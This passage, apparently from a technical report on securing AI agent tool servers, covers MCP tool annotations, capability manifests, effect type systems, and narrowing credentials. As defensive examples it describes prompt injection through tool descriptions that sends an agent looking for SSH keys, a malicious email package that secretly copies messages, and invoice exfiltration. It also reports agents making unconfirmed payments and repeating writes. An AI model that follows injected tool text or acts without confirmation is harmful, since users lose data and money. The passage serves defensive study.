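| Who can stop it quickly | Google, in every user's browser | Each user | The operator, or each user by disconnecting |

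For a local server, a sandbox can add the missing layer by blocking access to files and network addresses the server hasn't declared. This would have benefits and weaknesses similar to those of Chrome's extension permissions.

Google banned extensions from using remotely hosted code, which the developer can replace at any moment without review, but remote tools normally run this way. The operator of a remote tool can also show investigators a harmless version, as happened with The Great Suspender. Because the server can treat each caller differently, a researcher's test call may receive honest service while a customer's call does not.

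Remote servers have one advantage over a typical extension. An extension with access to all websites can read every page the user opens, whereas a remote server can access only what the agent sends it and what its credentials allow. A remote weather tool with no credentials can do much less harm than a malicious ad blocker. This advantage shrinks if the server's responses lead the agent to send more, as in the invoice case, or if the user gives the server credentials for an entire mailbox.

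Tool servers also have no equivalent of Chrome's ability to disable an installed extension remotely. Google was slow to act against The Great Suspender, but it eventually disabled the extension on users' machines. Deleting `postmark-mcp` from npm did not stop the installed copies, and removing a remote server from a registry doesn't disconnect clients that already have its address.

Even strict, Chrome-style enforcement would not have stopped the Postmark theft. An email tool for Postmark has to contact Postmark's servers, so an accurate manifest would have listed them. The malicious version added a hidden recipient to each message and sent the copies through the same service, so every connection would have matched the manifest. Blocking the copies would have required checking each email's recipients against those the user had approved.

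Chrome's rule for updates would have missed the change in all three hard cases, because it requires new consent only when an extension requests more permissions. In the Postmark case, the developer changed a line of code and needed no new permissions. In the Deadbugz and invoice cases, the servers changed the text that the agent read. A host could catch those two by asking for consent whenever a tool definition changes, but the user would still have to read the new text and recognise the danger.

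## Capability manifests and tool annotations

A capability manifest is a machine-readable statement of what a tool may do, such as which data it can read, which network addresses it can contact and what it can change. A Chrome extension's manifest limits the extension because the browser enforces it. If nothing enforces a manifest, its reliability depends on whoever wrote it.

Model Context Protocol's March 2026 review of its annotations distinguishes hints from contracts. A hint informs a decision and can be useful even if some servers get it wrong. A contract is a limit that some part of the system enforces. For example, "read-only" is a hint when an author writes it in a tool definition, but a contract when the database gives the tool an account that can't change anything. The review argues that a statement should be a contract if it is useful only when true.

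### MCP's four hints

MCP's tool annotations are all hints. Since March 2025, a server's author has been able to attach four yes-or-no values to a tool definition.

| Hint | Question | If the author leaves it out | What a client might do after the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add to it? | Yes | Show a milder warning or none |
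| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry automatically after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes | Check the result less closely for hostile text |

Each default is the more cautious answer, so a client that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy data, do extra harm if called again and contact outside parties. `openWorldHint` is the hardest to interpret, because "outside" could mean beyond the user's computer or beyond the company's network.

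The hints are too coarse to distinguish between the two email servers in the earlier example. The honest `send_email` tool would accurately be labeled not read-only, not destructive, not safe to repeat, and open-world. The author of the server that secretly copies each message could truthfully use the same four labels, since that server also only adds messages and contacts outside parties.

Tool annotations also don't indicate whether a tool can access private data. Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a guide for developers, points out that a tool correctly marked as read-only and closed-world could still read passwords from local files.

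Even careful authors can get the labels wrong. Vaughan's sample labels mark a tool that sends webhooks (automatic messages to other programs) as safe to repeat, and a tool that deletes a user as unsafe to repeat. In practice the reverse is often true, because a duplicate webhook may trigger a second order, whereas deleting a user who is already gone usually changes nothing.

### The dispute over untrusted hints

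Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use hints it couldn't trust, though he agreed that trustworthy hints would be very useful. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title.

The developers compromised on the current rule, under which clients distrust hints unless they trust the server, and each client decides how much weight to give the hints. In the documentation for MCP's TypeScript software kit, *ToolAnnotationsSchema* is closer to Hosmer's position, stating that clients should never base tool-use decisions on annotations from untrusted servers.

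The rule's effect depends on which servers a client counts as trusted. According to Model Context Protocol, most clients trust every installed server equally, which weakens the rule considerably. The victims in the Postmark case had installed the package themselves, and the manager in the invoice case had approved the outside server, so a typical client would have accepted hints from both servers.

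### Warnings and reassurances

Some hints need much less trust than others, which partly answers Spahr-Summers. Suppose an unknown author marks a tool as destructive, and the client responds by asking the user to confirm each call. If the label is wrong, the user wastes a few seconds. But if the author marks a destructive tool as read-only and the client stops asking, the user may lose files. A client can therefore act on a warning from anyone, but it needs a reason to trust the author before it removes a check.

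A reassuring label from an unknown author can even be evidence that a tool is malicious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 10,000 tools are malicious, and that all 50 are marked read-only to avoid approval prompts. If 6,000 of the 9,950 harmless tools are also marked read-only, then 50 of the 6,050 tools with that label are malicious, or about 0.8%, compared with 0.5% of all tools. The label would lower the probability that a tool is malicious only if malicious authors used it less often than honest ones.

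Warnings are limited too, because a client that follows MCP's defaults already treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous, so an explicit warning shouldn't change its behaviour. With the current four hints, an author can change such a client's behaviour only by marking a tool as safer than the defaults assume. Warnings are useful to clients that don't follow the defaults strictly, and Model Context Protocol notes that clients vary in this. They would also be useful for risks that clients don't otherwise assume, such as the risk that a particular result may contain an attack.

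Adding more warnings can also lead users to ignore them. Most participants in the Android studies ignored permissions during an installation, and people who must confirm every tool call are likely to become careless in the same way. A hostile tool author could exploit this by adding false warnings to harmless tools until users stopped reading warnings.

### Whether to use hints at all

The best argument for hints is that most tool developers are honest. *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026), by StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software, describes what happens without hints. The client receives tools called `list_contacts` and `delete_contact` with no risk label on either. The customer is left with a blanket policy, such as asking a person to approve every call or blocking every tool that writes data. Accurate hints would let the client run `list_contacts` without asking and request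 approval for `delete_contact`.

A shared vocabulary also lets one program apply the same policy to tools from many authors. An organisation might require approval for all destructive tools, or block open-world tools once an agent has read private data. Such a program can check the hints against other evidence, and a company that runs its own servers knows who wrote the hints. MCP doesn't supply this program. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* notes that the protocol has no built-in point for checking policy before a call, and presents an open-source toolkit that adds one. MCP's security group likewise assigns run-time enforcement to separate components called interceptors.

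Some policy programs rely on a tool's written description instead. Google Cloud's *Best practices* says that its semantic governance policies need accurate and complete descriptions, with more detail than a person would need. It recommends replacing "Search for items" with several sentences about what the tool searches and when to use it. More detail helps if the description is true, but the policy program has no more protection against a false description than the agent does.

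The main argument for ignoring hints is that a sandbox or a restricted account works whatever the tool's author has written. Model Context Protocol found that users were split over this. Developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmation prompts as an obstacle and rely on sandboxes, so they barely notice the hints, while businesses want many more hints.

The client can settle some of these cases with the formula for deciding whether to allow a call, counting the effort saved by skipping a prompt as the benefit. That benefit is small, so it is reasonable to skip prompts based on a read-only hint only when the possible loss is also small. For a tool with access to important files, the client needs stronger evidence, even if the tool's author is honest.

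### How clients and servers use the hints

Clients mostly use hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Vaughan's guide, which draws on OpenAI's documentation from April 2026, describes how OpenAI's command-line coding agent, Codex CLI, does this. Under its more permissive settings, Codex CLI may run a tool marked read-only without asking. It always asks about a tool marked destructive, even if the tool's author has also marked it read-only.

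Codex users can also block every tool from a given app that has a destructive or open-world label. The block is firm, but it depends on the tool author's label, so it would not stop a tool that deletes files but is falsely labeled "not destructive".

Codex lets users approve a tool from certain apps for the rest of a session. Daniel Vaughan reports that it stores the approval under the server, the connector and the tool's name. These stay the same when a server rewrites the tool's description, so if a server did that halfway through a session, as in the Deadbugz case, the approval would apparently still apply.

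Other clients rely less on the labels. In Vaughan's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a second model assesses an action's risk. Google's Gemini CLI has a planning mode that writes proposed changes to a file for the user to review.

A March 2026 Model Context Protocol review reported that no MCP client let users filter tools by their annotations, but a month later Vaughan described Codex settings that do so. OpenAI may have added these settings in between, or the review may have counted only filters in a client's visible interface. The closest equivalent the review found was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

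MCPProxy is a program that relays calls between agents and tool servers. Its *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a plan to raise an alert when a tool's hints change, for example from read-only to destructive. This could catch an honest author's change of design, but an attacker would leave the hints unchanged and so avoid the alert.

Hints are optional, and many servers ship without them, though the March review doesn't give a figure. Some companies label all their tools. Since July 2026, StackOne has declared the effects of each action it offers, for instance as a read or a write, and generated the standard hints from those declarations. This makes the hints less likely to differ from the declared effects, although both can still misdescribe what the code does.

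### Proposals for new annotations

Developers propose changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, set up a group to consider the SEPs about annotations together. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI facilitate the group, which can make recommendations but can't change the specification.

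Morrow's SEP-1862 addresses tools that can do several things. Posting as SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, he gives the example of a tool called `manage_files`, which can read files or delete them. Its author has to mark it as destructive because a label must cover the worst case, so users get warnings even when the agent only wants to read. Under the proposal, a client could first send a "preflight" request:

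```
client asks:      What are the labels for manage_files
                  if the action is "read"?
server replies:   read-only: yes, destructive: no
```

The reply would contain a complete tool definition with labels for that call. The same exchange could later show which permissions a call needs. Morrow says GitHub's MCP server has to request access to all of a user's code repositories, even if the user only wants to read public ones. A narrower request would reduce *L*, the possible loss.

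Preflight requests help most with servers that the client already trusts. They mainly replace a warning with a reassurance, and both come from the same server, so a dishonest server could answer "read-only" and then delete the files. The client must also send the intended arguments before the user approves the call. For an email tool, those arguments include the message, which a dishonest server could steal during the preflight request. Connor Peet of Microsoft, who likes the proposal, also warned that the reply might contain a new input schema that makes the agent's arguments invalid.

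SEP-1913, by Morrow and Reichel, would add trust and sensitivity labels to call results. A server could mark a result as sensitive, private, drawn from outside sources or possibly malicious, and record where it came from. According to MCP Blog (2026), a session's sensitivity could rise but never fall, a yes-or-no label marked "yes" for any source would also be "yes" for the combined data, and the list of sources would keep growing. Programs could then analyze combinations of calls, as they can with effect types.

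In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, kapil8811 of Microsoft offered experimental code for SEP-1913. It includes labels for health, financial and personal data, a program that applies policies, and a mock medical clinic with eight labelled tools. The tests check that the software handles labels correctly, but not whether real tool authors would supply true ones.

Developers have also discussed three simpler hints, which would mark tools that access private data, can send data out, or make changes that users can undo. `openWorldHint` currently covers two risks, receiving hostile text and leaking data, and a separate hint for sending data would distinguish them. WebMCP, a related system that lets web pages offer tools to agents, already has a hint for output that may contain untrusted content, according to Puppeteer's *WebMCPAnnotation interface*.

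SEP-1984 proposes a broader set of annotations to help organisations govern tools and to improve what users see. Jonathan Hefner, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainer, objected to an early draft because he couldn't tell what a client would do differently after reading the new annotations. The MCP project has since made this the first question for any new annotation, and also asks whether the annotation must be trusted to be useful and whether it helps a client reason about combinations of tools.

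None of the three SEPs had become part of MCP by late 2026. They are absent from MCP's index of accepted and final proposals, whose newest entry dates from October 5. MCP's roadmap, updated on November 16, does not list tool hints among its priorities. It does mention annotations, but these are labels for the audience and priority of content, and the maintainers may drop them because few developers use them.

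The next release of the specification is due on March 30, 2027, and proposals must be final about two and a half months earlier to be included. Older proposals also need a working group or the core maintainers to sponsor them before their next formal review. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* treats a new proposal without such a sponsor as a draft outside the formal process. Proposals outside the roadmap's priorities can still succeed, but they wait longer and must meet a higher standard.

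### Effect contracts

More detailed labels would still leave the author as the only source of information. The effect contract that Zhou and Zhang suggested in their November 2026 survey would draw on other evidence as well. Zhou and Zhang describe how three kinds could complement one another:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the code | Operations the tool could perform | Unavailable for closed services |
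| Records of past runs | Effects that actually occurred | Silent about effects that no run triggered |
| The developer's statements | What happens inside outside services | May be false or out of date |

If nobody can inspect a service, they suggest testing it in a sandbox, tracking outgoing data, and checking what the service returns. The contract would mark any effects that remain uncertain. Reviewers could also compare versions of the contract, so that a new recipient or outside action would prompt them to review the user's permission again.

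The aim is to satisfy this condition:

```
effects that the controls allow  ⊆  effects that the user's policy permits
```

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. A program can check this condition automatically only if three requirements are met. The policy and the effects must be in a formal language in which the program can always reach an answer. The program may overestimate which resources a call could affect, but it must not leave any out. Some form of confinement must block effects that bypass the checks. Users of a remote server usually can't meet this last requirement because they don't control the operator's machine.

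The monitor must also decide how to treat effects marked as uncertain. Treating them all as possible will block many harmless calls, but treating them as absent means relying on the developer's word again. Marking an effect "unknown" is still useful because it prevents the monitor from lowering its estimate of *p*, the probability of harm, without evidence. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts as a research direction, so there are no test results to show how well they would work.

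### A manifest for an email tool

The Postmark case shows what a detailed manifest can and can't do. The following is an invented manifest for the clean version of that email tool:

```
tool:            send_email
connects to:     Postmark's email service, nothing else
credential:      one Postmark API key
recipients:      the address in "to", nobody else
content:         the subject and body given in the call
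deletes:         nothing
tracking:        Postmark records opens and link clicks
```

An honest author would have needed the tracking line from the beginning, because even the clean version apparently had tracking turned on.

The malicious version then added a blind copy to each message. This would have made one line of the manifest false, but the manifest would have stayed the same because nothing would have forced the developer to edit it.

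| Line | Still true after the change? | What could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Connects to | Yes | A firewall on the user's machine |
| Credential | Yes | The system that gives the tool its key |
| Recipients | No | A program that compares the outgoing email with the call |
| Content | Yes | The same program |
| Deletes | Yes | A key that doesn't permit deletion |
| Tracking | Yes | Nothing needed, because the line is a warning |

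Used only as a hint, this manifest would not have helped the monitor. The clean and malicious versions would have had identical manifests and definitions, so comparing the current manifest with a stored one would have found no change. A firewall that enforced the first line would have let the copies through, as Chrome-style enforcement would have, so only enforcing the recipients line would have stopped the theft.

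An effect contract might have exposed the false recipients line, because users ran the package on their own machines. Code analysis could have found the added recipient, and so could a test run that recorded the outgoing email. But someone would have had to repeat the analysis for the new version before anyone used it. If the developer had offered the tool only as a closed remote service, the contract should have marked the recipients line as unverified from the start.

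The other two hard cases raise a different problem, because the agent causes part of the harm. In the Deadbugz case, a manifest stating that the tools only format and summarise text could have stayed true, because the server returned hostile instructions and the agent would have used other tools to look for the keys. In the invoice case, a manifest could have limited what the bank-details tool receives to the supplier's name and account number. If the host had enforced that limit, it would have blocked the call with the 30 invoices attached, even though the outside server remained hidden.

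## Effect types for tool calls

An effect type is a label from a fixed set, such as "read" or "destructive write", attached to an operation. MCP's hints describe one tool at a time, but some harm arises only when an agent combines tools. An agent may safely read a contact list or send an email, but an agent that does both can send the list to a stranger. Software can check what a whole task may do by combining the effect types of its steps.

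### Effect systems in programming languages

In most typed programming languages, a function's type describes the value it returns, such as a number or a piece of text. Lucassen and Gifford (1988), in *Polymorphic Effect Systems*, added a description of what running the function may do to stored data, and of which region of memory it may touch. Here are two invented functions with their types and effects:

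```
function        returns    effect
find_address    text       read(contacts)
save_draft      number     write(drafts)
```

The effects of a program follow from those of its parts. If a program calls these two functions and does nothing else, its effects are the union of theirs:

```
{ read(contacts) } ∪ { write(drafts) }  =  { read(contacts), write(drafts) }
```

A compiler can establish this without running the program. Lucassen and Gifford wanted to use the information to find which parts of a program could run at the same time on a parallel computer. *FX-87 performance measurements* reports an early test in which using this information made two benchmark programs 1.7 to 5.4 times as fast, although the simulated computer was based on unrealistic assumptions.

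In *Types and Effects* (Lucassen, 1987), the labels come from the programmer, who declares effects at certain points, and the compiler, which infers the rest and checks the declarations against the code. A function keeps its label even when the program stores the function in a data structure or passes it to another function. Lucassen needed this because, in such programs, nobody can list in advance which function will run at each point. Agents create a similar difficulty because they choose their tools as they go.

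### The EffectWorld scheme

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) applied the idea to tool calls in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, calendars, email and tasks, and a simulated shop with 17 different tools. Each tool has one of four effect types.

| Effect type | Meaning | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
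| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it for a value you already know |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | Find events | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move an event | Read the current data first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete an event, send an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

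The boundary between "write" and "destructive" depends on a call's consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but Kovalenko and Redchych class it as destructive because the sender can't take it back once the recipient has read it. MCP's `destructiveHint` has a narrower meaning, so an email tool can correctly set it to `false`.

Each tool also has a flag for whether repeating a call is harmless, and a footprint that lists the resources the tool reads and writes. The footprint is a pattern that the call's arguments fill in. For example, `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`. If the ID isn't known yet, the checker uses `event:*`, meaning the call could read or write any event.

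A program called a verifier replays the agent's calls and checks three safety rules:

- Every destructive call must follow a proposal that the user confirmed.
- The agent must not repeat a write that isn't safe to repeat.
- The agent must read existing data before changing it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to tell Alice that a meeting has moved. The agent looks up her address, saves a draft and sends it. With invented tool names, the labels might look like this:

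| Call | Effect type | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_contact("Alice")` | Read | `contact:alice` | Nothing |
| `create_draft(...)` | Write | Nothing | `draft:17` |
| `send_draft(17)` | Destructive | `draft:17` | `sent:*`, `inbox:alice` |

Combining the three calls gives the effects of the whole task:

```
reads:          contact:alice, draft:17
writes:         draft:17, sent:*, inbox:alice
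effect types:   read, write, destructive
```

The lookup breaks no rule. The draft is new, so the agent had no earlier version to read. But `send_draft` is destructive and the user hasn't confirmed anything, so the call triggers the confirmation rule. The agent can satisfy this rule by showing the user the draft and sending it only after the user agrees.

If the connection then fails and the agent sends the same draft again, the rule against repeated writes fires. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 experiment by Jiapeng Li in which even frontier agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

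The three rules don't cover where data goes. If an injected instruction made the agent paste the whole contact list into the draft, the combined footprint would include `contact:*` and Alice's inbox, but the sequence would still pass once the user had confirmed the email, perhaps without reading it. A monitor would need another rule about sending private data to other people.

### Models that saw the labels

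By default, the models in EffectWorld see each tool's name, description and parameters but not its effect type. Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on correct examples from the simulated office, mixed with public examples of tool use. Its success rate rose from 53% to 99% on similar office tasks and from 74% to 83% on shopping tasks, which weren't in the training data. The model wasn't shown any effect-type labels, although the researchers had used them to help produce and check the examples.

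The model became less careful with the unfamiliar shopping tools, so the researchers trained another version with the labels written into the tool descriptions. They also renamed the tools in a third of the office examples so that the model wouldn't associate confirmation with particular names.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Shopping tasks completed | Unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds in 547 tasks |
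|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained without labels | 82.6% | 24 |
| Trained with labels and some renamed tools | 83.9% | 19 |

The drop from 24 to 19 was not statistically significant. The share of purchases made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, but the untrained model had handled 75% of the purchase tasks correctly. Because the new version combined labels with renamed tools, the experiment can't show how much the labels contributed.

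The study's models had at most 4 billion parameters, and larger models may make better use of labels. But these results give little reason to rely on a model to follow the rules just because it is shown the labels. The verifier used the same labels to find every unconfirmed call without relying on the model. A monitor could also use them to apply the confirmation rule before each call.

Such a monitor would still depend on the quality of the confirmation. The simulated user in EffectWorld agrees to any proposal it recognises, even one to act on the wrong item, and the verifier accepts that agreement as confirmation.

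### Programs that can express only permitted effects

A developer can restrict the language in which an agent writes its instructions instead of checking its calls one by one. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) have the agent write short programs in Haskell, where a program's type includes the effects it may have. Their software, ELBA, checks each program's type before running it and returns any errors to the model so it can try again.

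In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography, and every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer defines an effect type called `BibIO`, whose three operations search DBLP, fetch an entry and add an entry to a file. The add operation accepts only entries of type `Trusted`, which the agent can obtain only by fetching them. The agent may sort and filter the entries freely. But if it tries to write an invented entry with Haskell's ordinary file-writing function, the program has the wrong effect type, and ELBA rejects it.

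In a test on 100 topics, none of the ELBA agent's 925 citations were false, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with a web search tool. The restriction also covers any subagents the program starts. A parent can give a subagent fewer permissions than its own, but not more.

Zhou and colleagues also tested policies on where data may flow, using 21 tasks from the Slack part of the AgentDojo benchmark. Under these policies, an agent loses privileges when it reads untrusted data. The models resisted all of the benchmark's standard attacks even without the policies, so the researchers simulated a worse case. Whenever a subagent received text containing an attack, they replaced its whole prompt with that text so it followed the attacker's instructions. Each model faced 735 such attacks.

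| Model | Attacks resisted, no policies | Attacks resisted, with policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The perfect scores include 29 runs that the benchmark had marked as successful attacks because the agent opened a certain web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed these by hand and found that no data had leaked. With the protection in place, the agents completed between 33% and 44% fewer tasks. A legitimate task may require an agent to read an outside page and then post a message, and the policy cannot distinguish this from an attack.

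Even so, ELBA did better than CaMeL, an earlier system in which the agent writes its whole program before reading any data. With policies on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. ELBA took about three times as long, mostly because its agents call the model again as new data comes in.

### Rules about order

*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a new language in which agents, tools and workflows all declare their effects. The language also tracks the order of the agent's requests, which helps with rules such as "ask before sending" that an unordered list of effects can't express.

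Let *a* be a request for approval and *s* a request to send an email. Leaving out the reading and drafting, the rule permits these sequences:

```
nothing at all, or a followed by any mixture of a and s
```

The compiler works out which sequences of requests a program could make. If the program asks for approval and sends only when the answer is yes, the possible sequences are *a* and *a s*, and the rule allows both. If it always sends before asking, the compiler rejects it. If only some paths break the rule, the compiler can let the program run with a monitor that stops any forbidden request.

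The same rule would also accept *a s s s*, in which one request for approval precedes three emails. It doesn't check whether the user said yes, so an ordinary condition in the program has to do that, and the system that carries out the requests must check that the user consented to each email. The ordering rule alone therefore protects less than its name, `ApprovedApply` in the paper's example, might suggest.

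A developer can test an agent by intercepting its writes so that nothing changes. In many effect systems, an intercepted write disappears from the program's declared effects. ETAS keeps it in the record of requests, so a supposedly read-only agent that tries to write will fail the check even during such a test.

Tan and colleagues built a coding agent in ETAS and ran part of it through 10 scenarios. That part finished normally in four and stopped at the expected point in the other six. They also wrote six small programs to test the compiler, which accepted the two valid ones and rejected the four with deliberate faults. The checks worked on the cases the researchers designed, but the study didn't test them against an attacker or a dishonest tool.

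### Labels taken from the operation itself

ClosureBound, a system for agents that use skills, instead takes its labels from trusted adapters (Zhu and Wang, 2026, *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*). Each protected operation, such as making a payment or sending a message, has an adapter that examines the actual request and produces a structured record of its effect. The record may include the payer, payee, currency and amount for a payment, or the channel, recipients and kind of data for a message.

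The monitor compares this record with what the user authorised. It treats each authorisation as a unit, so an agent can't combine parts of two. For example, an agent authorised to pay vendor A $500 for billing and to refund customer B $50 is not authorised to pay customer B $500. If an agent makes the same payment through a web form instead of a payment tool, a suitable adapter produces the same record, so the monitor applies the same check.

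Each authorisation also applies only to an exact set of code. ClosureBound computes a fingerprint of the skill and everything it depends on, including files, packages, other skills and services, and checks it again just before the effect becomes permanent. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, a user authorises a payment skill, and one of its helper programs later updates itself. The new helper contacts an analytics company and changes the payment's recipient. The fingerprint changes even though the skill's own files and signature don't, so the old authorisation no longer works.

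Zhu and Wang tested ClosureBound on 40 cases they wrote, 32 unsafe and 8 harmless, and it gave the intended answer in all of them. A reduced version that checked effects but not the identity of the code allowed 16 of the unsafe cases. Another reduced version, which checked both in advance but not again at the last moment, allowed 8 unsafe cases. Because Zhu and Wang also wrote the software and used synthetic records, the perfect score shows that the design is consistent but doesn't measure how often it would stop real attacks.

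The three designs depend on different people to get the labels right:

| Design | What has a label | Who supplies it | When the check happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-Based Agent Control | Each function the agent may use | The application's developer | Before the program runs, with some checks during it |
| ETAS | Each operation the agent may request | The application's developer | Before the program runs, and again during it if necessary |
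| ClosureBound | Each actual request at a protected operation | A trusted adapter | Just before the effect becomes permanent |

### When a label is false

An effect checker proves facts about combinations of operations, but it has to assume that the label on each outside tool is correct. Suppose an agent looks up a supplier with an outside tool and then summarises the result:

```
assumed:     lookup_supplier only reads supplier records
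proved:      summarise has no effects
conclusion:  the whole task only reads supplier records
```

If `lookup_supplier` also copies each query to a competitor, the conclusion is false even though every step of the reasoning is valid. A better checker or a longer proof wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the assumption about what the tool does.

Lucassen's compiler could check a function's label against its code. Haskell has a function that hides effects from the type system, but Zhou and colleagues can exclude it by restricting agents to a safe part of the language. No restriction on the agent's language can control the code on a third party's server. Zhou and colleagues' main theorem covers the sequence of tool calls that a program makes, not what each tool does once called. Tan and colleagues explicitly assume in their proofs that the outside operations "produce no unreported effects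 or requests".

Longer tasks are also more likely to encounter a false label, because they tend to use more tools. Shi and colleagues' checker flagged about 2.5% of the tools in their collection mainly for undeclared side effects. If effect labels were wrong at that rate and the errors were independent, a task that used ten tools would have about a 22% chance of encountering at least one false label. The real figure could be quite different, because mistakes cluster on certain servers and tool authors might take more care over formal labels than over prose.

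Effect types are still useful despite this objection, because they reduce the number of things someone has to check. An agent with 20 tools can make 8,000 different sequences of three calls, but a reviewer only has to verify 20 labels. The labels are most useful when the tools match their labels but the agent isn't behaving as the user intended, as in the situation Zhou and colleagues simulated. In the Deadbugz case, the poisoned text contained instructions for the agent to look for SSH keys. An agent whose programs could only format text and edit one project folder would have had no permitted way to read them.

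A cautious developer can also assume the worst about an outside tool. Any remote tool may disclose its arguments to its operator, so the label "may disclose everything it receives" never understates the risk to those arguments. In the invoice case, a rule against sending confidential data to such a tool could have prevented the theft without any declaration from the server's author, although the rule would need an exception for the supplier's bank details. An email service must receive the whole message, so under the worst-case label the only options are to trust the operator or not send the email.

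### What trusted adapters can cover

If the tool's author may lie, someone else can supply the label. ClosureBound's adapters do this, and they also describe each request as it happens. An adapter can still contain mistakes, but its author has no reason to deceive the user, and a reviewer can read its code.

This approach has limited coverage because someone has to write, test and maintain an adapter for each kind of protected operation. One adapter for a payment service can cover every tool that pays through it, so the work grows more slowly than the number of tools. But actions that bypass the adapters aren't checked, and Zhu and Wang exclude them from their guarantees.

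Some operations are also hard to describe in advance. A short command on the user's computer may run a program that changes files selected only as it runs. If the adapter can't predict the command's effects, it must block the command or give it a very broad label, such as "may write any file in this folder and contact these sites". Broad labels keep the reasoning sound but make the monitor block more harmless work, unless the user authorises the whole range.

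Identifying all the code is difficult too. Zhu and Wang examined 526 public skills that came with extra files and found that only 21 named all of those files in their main instructions. A program can easily list the files in a folder, but a skill may also download packages or contact services while it runs. ClosureBound blocks a task if it can't identify everything that could affect the result. Every update that matters also requires a new authorisation, unless the user has approved a range of versions in advance.

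Remote services are the largest gap. An adapter can confirm that the agent is connected to the right address, check that the tool's definition hasn't changed, and accurately describe what the agent sends. But Zhu and Wang acknowledge that their system doesn't establish that a remote service is honest.

### The Postmark case

Effect labels on the email tool would not have exposed the malicious version in the Postmark case, because the clean version would have had the same labels. An unenforced manifest would have failed in the same way. Under EffectWorld's scheme, both versions would have triggered the confirmation rule, and the user would have agreed to send the message to Alice. A Haskell or ETAS program that called the tool would have passed the same checks with either version, because the agent's request was the same.

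ClosureBound could have detected the change in two ways. One was through the package's fingerprint, which would have changed with the code and invalidated the old authorisation. That would have protected existing users only if someone had inspected the new code before approving it. Users who had already approved several clean versions might well have approved the next. Anyone who first installed the tool at version 1.0.16 would have had no earlier fingerprint to compare it with.

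An adapter that examined recipients could have caught the copy itself, but only if it stood between the package and Postmark's email service. An adapter between the agent and the package would have been too early:

| Field | Agent's request to the package | Package's request to Postmark |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Alice | Alice |
| Blind copy | No such field | The developer's address |

If the adapter had received the second request, it would have recorded two recipients, and the monitor would have blocked the email because the user had authorised only one. The adapter would have received it if, for instance, it had run on the user's machine alongside the package, held the Postmark key and sent the emails itself, so that the package had to submit each message to it. The package could still have sent the text somewhere else, so the user would also have needed a sandbox or firewall to block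 other connections.

If the developer had offered the same tool as a remote service, the request to Postmark would have come from the developer's machine, where the user couldn't have placed an adapter. An adapter on the user's side would have recorded one email to Alice, as the agent had requested.

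## Limiting what a tool can do

A monitor that doesn't know what a tool call does may still know the most it could do, its effect ceiling. This limit depends on the credentials, files, network connections and data available to the tool, which the user or host can often control without the tool author's help. A payment tool that holds a $50 prepaid card can't spend more than $50, even if its author is dishonest.

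In the formula for deciding whether to allow a call, the ceiling caps *L*, the loss from a harmful call. If the monitor has so little information about the payment tool that it puts the probability of theft at 10%, the expected loss is still at most $5. This calculation relies on whatever enforces the limit, in this case the card company, and not on the tool's description.

Limiting a tool's access is usually better than blocking the tool. Most tools with access to a whole mailbox probably never misuse it, so a monitor that blocked them all would block a lot of useful work.

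### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Many tools act on a user's account with another service, such as an email provider. OAuth, a common standard, lets the user authorise a program to do this without giving it the account's password. The service issues a token whose scopes state the kinds of action it permits. When the tool server makes a request, the service checks the token and refuses anything outside its scopes. A dishonest tool server can't skip this check, because the service runs it on its own machines.

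The check achieves little if the scopes are too broad. In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, to which users grant blanket access. Its tools may then be able to read and write to all of a user's code repositories, private and public. A malicious or compromised tool could copy text from a private repository into a public one without the user noticing. A read-only token for a single public repository would prevent the tool from reading the private text or publishing it.

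*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MCP recommends that clients start with minimal scopes and request more when needed. But even the narrowest scope a service offers may be broad. For example, a permission to send mail doesn't specify which mail, as Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI*.

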